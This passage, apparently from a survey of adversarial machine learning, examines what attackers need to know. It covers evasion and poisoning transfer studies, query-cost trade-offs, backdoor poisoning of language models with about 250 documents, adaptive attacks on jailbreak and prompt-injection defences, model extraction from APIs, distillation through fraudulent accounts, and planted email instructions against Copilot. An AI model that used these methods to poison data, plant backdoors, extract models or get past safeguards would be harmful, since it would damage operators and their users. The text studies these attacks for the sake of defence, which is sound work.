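For example, let ε be 1 and the target's gradient g be (3, 4), which has length 5. The informed attacker raises the loss by 5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with g, so it raises the loss by 4.8. A cruder surrogate uses only the first feature and has gradient (5, 0). Its cosine is 0.6, and it raises the loss by 3. So an attacker can raise the loss almost as much without recovering the target's weights if its model puts roughly the same relative weight on each feature.

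The length of g depends only on the target. A learner that penalises large weights tends to keep g short, which protects it against both informed and uninformed attackers.

#### How good the substitutes have to be

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and sent the targets no queries. The attacks still transferred between most types of classifier, and did about as well when the attacker had only a fifth as many images. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model if it can get a small amount of similar data. But both sets of images came from the same public collection, so an attacker with less similar data, such as a spammer who collects mail to imitate a company's private mail, may do worse.

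Simple surrogates worked best for evasion. A complex model's loss has many small dips and peaks that change when the model trains on a different sample, so an attack computed on it may exploit one that the target's loss doesn't have. A simple model has a smoother loss, so an attack that works on it is more likely to work on the target too, although it has to change the input more.

The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app but remove none. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were much more robust in this test than in the digit test. One tree in the digit test checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack that slightly altered nearly every pixel easily crossed such thresholds. The malware attack changed only a few features, so it seldom affected all the trees.

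Poisoning needed a closer match between surrogate and target. The best surrogate usually had about the same complexity as the target, so Demontis and colleagues advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the learner penalises complexity. The strength of that penalty is the learner's λ in the prediction games of Brückner and colleagues, and an outsider cannot observe it directly.

In a few cases, poison computed on a surrogate did more damage than poison computed on the target itself. More knowledge can't weaken the best possible attack, but the attacker may not find that attack if the search for poisoned points gets stuck on a rough loss surface. A white-box experiment can therefore underestimate the worst-case damage.

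### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

A surrogate usually replaces the data, the algorithm and the parameters together, which makes it hard to tell which loss hurts the attacker. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, varied four things separately:

- **Features:** which features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** what it knows about the learning algorithm.
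- **Instances:** which training examples it has.
- **Leverage:** which features it can change.

The framework is called FAIL, after these initials. Leverage is a power rather than a kind of knowledge, but an attacker needs both. Suciu and colleagues included features because security companies hide them more often than they hide the algorithm, while most earlier research on transfer had varied the algorithm.

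They ran three sets of tests. One used an existing evasion attack to try to make a neural network read a handwritten digit as a different digit of the attacker's choice. The other two used StingRay, their own poisoning attack, which tries to get one chosen input misclassified without affecting the rest. They tested StingRay against a classifier of small photographs and an Android malware detector. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

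| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Sight of some features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Control over some features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 12–32% |

Hidden features hurt the attacker most in the digit and malware tests. In the digit test, the attacker couldn't see a border of 3 or 6 pixels around each image. In the malware test, it succeeded 12% of the time when it saw 60% of the features and 3% of the time when it saw 20%. With features hidden, the attacker's surrogate was a poor copy of the detector because it had to fit the labels without the features that the detector relied on.

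In some runs, limiting which features the attacker could change reduced its success almost as much as hiding features from it. When the digit attacker could alter only 18% of the image, its success rate fell to 4%, but with 62% it did as well as with the whole image. The malware attacker could change only features listed in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. This limit lowered its success rate from 50% to 32% when it had all the training data, and to 12% when it had only about 1% of the data.

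The success of poisoning the photograph classifier hardly depended on what the attacker knew. Suciu and colleagues note that suitable network designs are publicly available for many image tasks, so a good surrogate is easier to build. Having less control helped the attacker slightly, probably because smaller changes left the rest of the classifier's behaviour intact and made the poison less conspicuous.

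An attacker that does not query the target model may not realise how little it knows. The malware attacker that saw 20% of the features succeeded 79% of the time against its own surrogate but only 3% of the time against the real detector. In a game, a player that overestimated its chance of success this way would launch attacks that a better-informed player would not.

#### Why the two studies disagree

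When the attacker lost access to the training data, the success rate of Suciu and colleagues' digit attack fell from 80% to 19% or less, yet Demontis and colleagues found that similar attacks transferred well without that data. The attacks had different goals. Suciu and colleagues' attacker had to make the model output one particular wrong digit out of nine. Demontis and colleagues used only two digits, and their attacker pushed each image as far towards the wrong class as the rules allowed, which makes transfer more likely. Suciu and colleagues attribute success rates above 80% in earlier work to the way those attackers generated extra training data, which brought the surrogate closer to the target.

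A low success rate therefore measures how well a particular attack works with missing information, and a better attack might succeed more often. The fall to 3–7% is good evidence that hiding features would stop this evasion method, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, who could choose another method.

#### Full knowledge with little control

Suciu and colleagues also gave the attacker complete knowledge of two systems that use data it couldn't fully control. One predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using tweets and public databases. The attacker could post misleading tweets but couldn't edit the databases, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. The other predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attack worked 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the relevant features and 5% when it could influence few. The main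 constraint on these attackers was their limited control over the data, which the term "white-box" doesn't describe.

The attacker didn't control the labels in any of these tests. For the malware detector, Suciu and colleagues built poisoned apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners, to see how it would label them. VirusTotal labeled 89% of the poisoned apps harmless, counting only those whose originals it still considered harmless. So at least for this detector, an attacker could often get the labels it wanted without influencing the people or programs that assign them.

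### Transfer with the learner's own data

More recent transfer attacks on images succeed much more often, partly because they assume the attacker knows or has more. *SoK* collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, most from 2022 or later. It selected 20 and grouped their reported results by what the attacker had. The table gives average error rates for undefended classifiers.

| What the attacker had | Error rate, ImageNet | Error rate, CIFAR-10 |
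|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 96–100% | 99.96% |
| Scores in answer to queries | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels in answer to queries | 99.5% | not reported |
| No access, but the training data and details of the training procedure | 72–93% | 93% |

The last row leaves out one ImageNet attack with an error rate of 19%, for which there was too little data to compare.

A modern transfer attacker therefore does nearly as well as one who knows the parameters. But most of the transfer attacks trained their surrogates with the learner's own training procedure, and *SoK* notes that the papers assumed this without stating it. An outsider might know the procedure for a published model, but would have to guess it for a private one.

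The attacker's data seem to matter even more. On CIFAR-10, attackers with the actual training data caused errors 93% of the time, those with other data from the same distribution 87%, and one with unrelated data 47%. These figures come from different attacks on different models, so the gap between 93% and 87% may not be due to the data. The 47% figure is for a single custom-built classifier, so it suggests that unrelated data can weaken an attack but doesn't reliably show by how much.

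*SoK* also reports that one transfer attack, a generator that Bose and colleagues trained against a whole class of models, did about as well against defended models as two white-box attacks did. But the attacks were tested on different defended models. The generator caused error rates of 41–52% on four of its five targets, and the white-box attacks caused error rates of 34–47% on theirs. The generator's fifth target had gone through a standard form of adversarial training, and its error rate rose only from 13% to 22%. Lack of access may therefore still make an attack much less effective when the target has a strong defence.

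Fenaux and colleagues' more recent experiment on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. An attacker that prepared its images on an undefended surrogate, wrongly assuming the target was also undefended, would have expected nearly twice the success it got.

### What a query costs

Attackers who can send queries hardly need a surrogate, but they may need many queries. The Boundary Attack, an early attack that used only labels, took more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes to an image. Later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* compared five methods on ImageNet and also counted flagged queries, which the classifier put in the class the attacker was trying to escape. The table shows the median for each image.

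| Limit on the change | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distance | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Overall distance | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Overall distance | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| Overall distance | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Largest change to any pixel | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| Largest change to any pixel | RayS | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because an attacker who sees only labels has to keep testing both sides of the boundary. Researchers had mostly tried to reduce the total, which makes sense if every query costs the same. A social network, however, lets people upload hundreds of holiday pictures but may suspend an account that uploads a few explicit ones. The attacker's real cost is

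total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c is the extra cost of a flagged one. If each flagged query cost the attacker an account, even RayS would use up 244 accounts to disguise one image.

The attacker can trade cheap queries for expensive ones. Suppose it has an accepted image and a blocked one, and wants to find the boundary between them to within a thousandth of the distance. It has three options:

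- **Halving the interval** takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged.
- **Small steps from the accepted side** take up to 1,000 queries, but the search ends at the first flagged one.
- **Large steps, then small steps within the last large one**, take up to about 63 queries, with 2 flagged.

With c₀ = 1, the total is about 10 + 5c for halving, 1,000 + c for small steps and 63 + 2c for the mixed search. Halving has the lowest total if c is below about 18, small steps if c is above about 940, and the mixed search in between. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, in which someone drops eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which an egg survives the fall.

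A version of RayS based on this idea needed 103 to 181 flagged queries in three sets of tests, less than half as many as the original, but it made two to three times as many queries in total. On a commercial detector of explicit images, it reduced the median number of flagged queries from 172 to 79. The trade-off was much worse for attacks that limit the overall distance. The stealthiest of these reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but sent 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones.

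These counts treat each query separately. A learner that keeps a log can also look for suspicious sequences, such as hundreds of nearly identical images from one account. An attacker that takes small steps to avoid flags makes that sequence longer, so it may become easier to spot in the log. If the learner's rule for sequences is secret, the attacker doesn't know whether small or large steps are riskier. It could spread its queries over several accounts, but it was trying to reduce the number of accounts it needs.

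Real systems also restrict what an attacker can submit. Laboratory attacks often change pixels by tiny fractions, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker limited to these files can't place an image exactly on the decision boundary. This is presumably why the commercial detector was harder to evade than the laboratory models. Lowd and Meek's theory avoids these difficulties by letting the attacker submit any list of feature values.

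### How much poison, and in how large a training set

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, observed that researchers had tested poisoning attacks with identical goals under different and often unrealistic conditions. They found that success was very sensitive to those conditions and that existing methods may not work in realistic ones. They built a common benchmark for comparing attacks fairly. A high success rate in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could achieve similar success against a learner with different data or settings.

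One of these conditions is the amount of poison. Researchers usually state it as a share of the training set, which works for comparing small classifiers. Large language models train on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so even a tiny share can be a huge number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

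The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The behaviour in this case was producing gibberish, which is harmless. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models in all.

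A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work that assumed the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. The comparison below uses their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

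| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of documents, the attacker can plan it without knowing the size of the training set, which developers may not disclose. If the attack needed a fixed share of the training set instead, the attacker would have to estimate that size, and larger models would be safer. The attacker also needs to know less about the model, since the same number of documents worked across a twentyfold range of model sizes. The attacker could even test the attack on a small model it trained itself, provided the pattern holds for the behaviour it wants.

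The opposite happened with the detector that flags computers for sending too many emails. The more clean records the learner had, the more extreme the poisoned record had to be, because each clean record pulled the mean back. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them probably does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

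They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a small data set) to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

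The timing of the poison still made some difference. When the poisoned examples came in dense clusters, it took more of them to implant the backdoor. The German backdoor also weakened slowly when training continued on clean data alone. An attacker who posts documents on the web can't control when the model trains on them or how much clean training follows, and so can't be sure that 250 will be enough.

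Souly and colleagues also placed the documents directly in the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses. Knowing how those filters work may matter more than knowing the size of the data set. The count of 250 also doesn't apply to every goal, since a model may need more examples to learn a complicated behaviour than to learn to produce gibberish.

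### Telling the attacker about the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied more widely, Kerckhoffs's principle is that security shouldn't depend on a secret design, because designs leak and take much longer to replace than keys.

Most classifiers have nothing that works like a key, so if an attacker discovers the features or the weights, the learner has to rebuild or retrain the model. The closest equivalent in the games described earlier is the secret random draw in Dritsoula and colleagues' model, because the defender can repeat the draw at any time.

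Researchers apply the principle to defences by testing them against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker must still stay within the stated limits, such as how far it may change an image. If the learner modifies the defence, the attacker may study the new version and try again.

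The paper also recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, not by the best single attack overall. Suppose there are ten images, and one attack fools the classifier on the first five while another fools it on the last five. The classifier is right half the time against either attack alone. But an attacker who knows the defence can choose the attack that works on each image, so the classifier is always wrong. Testing with one fixed attack puts the attacker at a disadvantage by making it move first.

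Many defences failed once attackers knew about them:

- In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading conference and at least partly circumvented seven.
- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more. The researchers who proposed these had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.
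- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences for language models. These defences try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model processes.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of strategies rather than at random, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't mean that every defence fails. It does show that a test by a defence's own designers is poor evidence of its strength, even when the designers know the defence fully and try to use that knowledge. An attacker who knows the defence must still search well for an attack, because a half-hearted search makes a weak defence look strong.

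A single successful adaptive attack refutes the worst-case claim that a defence withstands every change within certain limits, provided the attack stays within those limits. This holds however unlikely it is that anyone outside a laboratory would find the attack. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist.

Adaptive tests are weak evidence of how often real attackers would succeed. They usually give the attacker access to the model, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that nobody can automate such attacks, because each needs careful tuning to the defence. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. A well-funded attacker with a valuable target might think this effort worthwhile, but a spammer trying to get past one filter might not. The knowledge can still be easy to get, because anyone can read about a published defence, and an expert who works out an attack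 can share it with people who couldn't have designed it.

Some defences still give partial protection when the attacker has the model's parameters. *SoK* lists results for two white-box attacks, which raised the average error rate of a dozen defended CIFAR-10 models from about 13% to about 42%. Undefended models erred almost every time under attack. On ImageNet, one of the two attacks raised the average error rate of five defended models from 39% to 69%.

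Suciu and colleagues found that hiding features was the most promising protection for their malware detector, which seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. The two are compatible if the detector's owner hides the features but doesn't rely on their staying hidden. Poisoning succeeded 3–12% of the time when the attacker couldn't see all the features and 50% of the time when it knew everything. The lower rates apply while the features stay secret, and the owner should plan for the higher one in case the feature list leaks.

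## What attackers on deployed systems could see and query

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the attacker would know. What an attacker knows about a deployed system depends on what the operator publishes, sells or fails to protect, and on how much effort the attacker puts into finding out.

Documented cases come from two groups. Researchers attack a system to see whether an attack would work, sometimes with the operator's consent, and publish the result. Criminals and competitors attack for gain and rarely publish anything. A researcher's success is evidence of what an outsider could learn, but only the behaviour of criminals and competitors is evidence of what attackers find worth learning.

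*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit research organisation MITRE still updates, covers both groups. It rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where realized means seen in real incidents. The July 2026 version rates collecting public models, data and configuration files as realized, but searching preprints for a target's methods as only demonstrated.

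### Open weights and leaked weights

A developer that releases a model's weights gives every attacker the trained parameters and the architecture. Attackers can then compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from queries. They can also run as many tests as their computers allow without any operator seeing them, so account limits and logs offer no protection. The developer can't take the release back. If it publishes a safer version, systems that still run the old one remain exposed, and attackers can study both.

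The attacker may still lack the training data, because developers can release weights without it. An open release therefore helps an evader more than a poisoner.

Many systems are partly open. MITRE notes that organisations often take a public architecture and train it on private data. An attacker who recognises the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate. If the organisation also started from public weights, the attacker has those and lacks only the changes made by training on the private data.

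Secret weights can also leak. In one ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. The packages contained 1,453 different AI models, and about 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents as well as read them. In another case, a researcher opened an account in a company's name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Employees thought the account was official and uploaded private models to it, which gave the researcher full access to them.

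In a third case, researchers found unprotected clusters of computers running AI workloads for several organisations. Anyone who could reach these clusters over the network could run code on them and look for models to copy. Criminals had already reached some of the clusters, which contained software for mining cryptocurrency. The case attributes only the theft of computing power to actual intruders.

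### Copying a hosted model from its answers

A hosted service returns only answers, but these can be enough to reconstruct a simple model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on services that train a model on a customer's data and then answer queries to it. Most of the services they examined returned a precise confidence value with each label. For logistic regression with weights w and a constant β, the confidence p satisfies

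log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough. Suppose a model has two features and the service returns 27% for (0, 0), 73% for (1, 0) and 88% for (0, 1). The left side is then about −1, 1 and 2, so β is −1 and the weights are 2 and 3. With a decision tree, the attacker can instead use the confidence values to tell the branches apart and explore them one by one.

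The table shows the attacks on two commercial services. Each copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

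BigML's minimum charge for 1,000 queries ranged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the subscription, so the longest attack would have cost about $0.40 to $20. Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts, so they did not extract any customer's model.

The services also told users some of what Biggio and Roli list as attacker knowledge, including which features a model took as input. Some named the type of model or gave statistics about the training data, but Google didn't say which training algorithm it used. Withholding the confidence values made extraction harder but didn't prevent it. Some attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

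Large language models have far too many parameters for these methods, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. It computes these scores by multiplying its internal state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix with one row per token. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways.

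The attacker collects lists of scores until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the model's width, h. If h were 1, for example, every list would be a multiple of the same list, and two answers would be enough to see this. The attacker can also recover the matrix from these lists, apart from an unknown h × h transformation.

Some commercial services returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The attack combined these two options to recover the full list of scores, which no commercial service was known to return. The table gives the results for five OpenAI models.

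| Model | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed the widths. To protect the weights, the researchers didn't extract the whole layer from the last three models. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues proposed forbidding queries that use both options at once, since the attack costs ten times as much when they can't be combined.

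The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. An attacker who had paid to extract it would still have had to treat the rest of the model as a black box.

### Limits, bans and replacement accounts

Lowd and Meek assume the attacker can make unlimited queries, but commercial services can limit queries and close accounts. These measures protect a model less when the attacker can easily open new accounts.

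In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

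Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests to make the copying harder to detect.

A single prompt often looked harmless, but the campaigns could be recognized by patterns such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so replacing the model didn't leave this attacker with outdated information for long.

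Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. They rest on Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has an interest in how the public sees the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and supports US export controls, which it says such copying undermines.

If its figures are roughly right, bans don't stop a well-funded attacker from making millions of queries. Bans may work better against evasion than against model copying, because someone copying a model can send ordinary queries, while an evader has to send queries that get flagged. Disguising one image with RayS might use up 244 accounts, in which case a network of 20,000 accounts would last for only about 80 images.

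An attacker can avoid the victim's limits by testing on another copy of the product. In an ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Zenity planted instructions in an email that a victim's Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, would read. They developed the wording by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot. In another case, researchers tested their prompts on the public interface of an email assistant's underlying model before attacking the assistant. The intended victim would not see the tests in either case.

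Other systems give outsiders little to query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision depends on several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference.

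An expert may not need many queries. In 2021, teams competed to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a detector they could only query. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Query counts leave out the time people spend thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort.

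### Writing to training data without reading it

Theoretical models of poisoning usually assume that the attacker can read the learner's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked instead how an outsider could get examples into one. Their attacker knows only the list of web addresses that a data set's publisher has made public.

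Publishers of large image collections often can't distribute the images themselves because of size, privacy or copyright, so they publish the address and caption of each image, and users download the images later. Some of the domains that host the images expire, and anyone who buys one controls what later users receive from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, for $60 a year.

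That share is about 40,000 images, but an attack can work with far fewer. In a simulation on a private copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time, although the attacker couldn't change any captions. The attacker can choose domains by the public captions of their images and doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data.

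Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each of ten collections and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image. Older collections were generally easier to attack because more of their domains had expired. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, published in 2014.

Another version of the attack depends on timing. Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. An outsider can predict roughly when the snapshot process will reach a given article, and a false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site. The attacker needs to know the snapshot schedule but nothing about the model that will be trained on the snapshot.

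After the researchers warned the maintainers, six collections adopted checks that let users detect altered images. For snapshots, the researchers suggested collecting articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

They also looked for evidence that anyone had already used expired domains to poison training data, and found none. In one collection, a single domain had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found no such domain. Even slight write access may still be useful to an attacker, because a small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents can implant a backdoor in a language model.

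### Features and scores in two security products

Two older ATLAS cases show how much an attacker can do with only partial information about a detector. Both were exercises by researchers, according to PromptRiskDB's copies of the ATLAS records, *ProofPoint Evasion* and *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*.

Proofpoint filters email for businesses, and its software wrote details of its spam scoring into message headers. If a customer's mail system returned a message sent to an invalid address, the sender could read those details. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them, and used it to write emails that got past the real filter.

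Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives several reasons why the flaw mattered less than it seemed. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail separately for each recipient. The copied score was also an intermediate value that didn't directly determine whether a message was blocked. These are plausible obstacles, but the response reports no test of how quickly a surrogate stopped being useful, and a filter can change its rules every five minutes while still scoring the same words favourably for months. Proofpoint also told customers how to stop returned messages from revealing scores.

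Researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, studied how Cylance's antivirus product turned a file into features and found that it relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a file. The product treated strings from a certain video game as strong evidence that a file was harmless, so the researchers added some of them to malware, much as spammers have long padded messages with words common in legitimate email.

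According to Skylight's account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the attack worked on all ten of the most important malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek put the figure for the larger sample at over 83%. Cylance responded by adding protection against tampering, changing the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, expected the update to stop these particular strings and make others harder to find, but didn't expect an easy solution to the general weakness.

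These attackers didn't have the learner's complete training data, and the published accounts don't suggest they needed it. Leaked scores were enough in one case and knowledge of the features in the other. The Cylance case also fits Suciu and colleagues' finding that hiding features did the most to protect a malware detector.

An attacker's knowledge of a system can stay useful after an upgrade. Miao and colleagues (2023) tested a new version of Google's phishing detector, which uses two classifiers that a page has to get past. An evasion technique developed against the old version still worked on one of them.

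### What phishers do instead

Criminals seem to use less information than these researchers did. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used gradient-based or other adversarial examples and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites.

In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found methods known for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), a summary of a talk by two of the researchers, reports 11 evasion tactics in current use.

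Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. To analyse these messages, they had to overcome cloaking, in which a site hides its real content from automated visitors. Cloaking requires the attacker to know that a scanner will visit, but not how the scanner's classifier works. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream copyrighted video and get past automated filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers tolerate these obvious changes, so the attackers don't need the tiny alterations that many laboratory attacks use.

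These attackers, like Biggio and Roli's "zero-knowledge" attacker, know what the system is meant to detect and can guess which features it uses. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) likewise places real attackers somewhere between full knowledge and none, and says that the changes they make are often very simple.

The phishing cases are evidence of what attackers choose to do, which may be less than they could do. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker takes the easiest route to its goal, so one who can evade a detector by guessing has no reason to train a surrogate model. If a better detector stopped the guesses, some attackers might try to learn more. Gradient attacks can succeed against real products. In an ATLAS case copied in PromptRiskDB, researchers used gradients on a surrogate to alter malware, and most of the altered files evaded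 the targeted antimalware model.

An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. This is still a systematic search, so evidence that criminals don't compute gradients doesn't show that they never search.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these cases are attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report. If careful attacks are harder to notice than crude ones, incident records will make attackers look less sophisticated than they are.

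Suppose criminals make 900 crude attacks and 100 based on optimisation, and operators notice 10% of the crude ones but only 1% of the others. The operators will record 90 crude attacks and one optimised attack, so optimised attacks will make up about 1% of the record although they are 10% of all attacks. If operators noticed slightly fewer optimised attacks, the record might not contain any.

Operators may have little chance of noticing an attack. An early version of MITRE's catalogue, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added Cylance case study*, says that machine learning systems in production have "little to no logging and alerting". Victims may also not disclose the attacks they do notice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, claims to be the first publication to estimate how many real incidents the media missed.

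Each of the main samples leaves something out:

- The phishing pages were ones that made the detector uncertain. A page that it confidently accepted as harmless wouldn't be among them, and a successful optimised attack might produce exactly such a page.
- The phishing emails were ones that recipients recognised and reported, so the most convincing are missing.
- Anthropic could count only the accounts it had linked to a campaign.
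- Researchers have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, so their cases probably make systems look easier to attack than they are.

Looking for traces of a particular attack, as the study of expired domains did, gives stronger evidence than an empty database. But that study looked for only one way of altering data, in two collections. Even a captured example may not show whether its maker guessed or computed it, because both methods can produce the same page. At the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

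The table sets each assumption against the documented cases. "R" marks work by researchers, and "A" marks actual or alleged attackers.

| Assumption about the attacker | Cases in which it held | Cases in which it failed or held only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the trained parameters | Any open-weight release; exposed registries and the false company account (R); simple models copied from Amazon and BigML (R) | OpenAI's language models, where the attack reached only one layer (R) |
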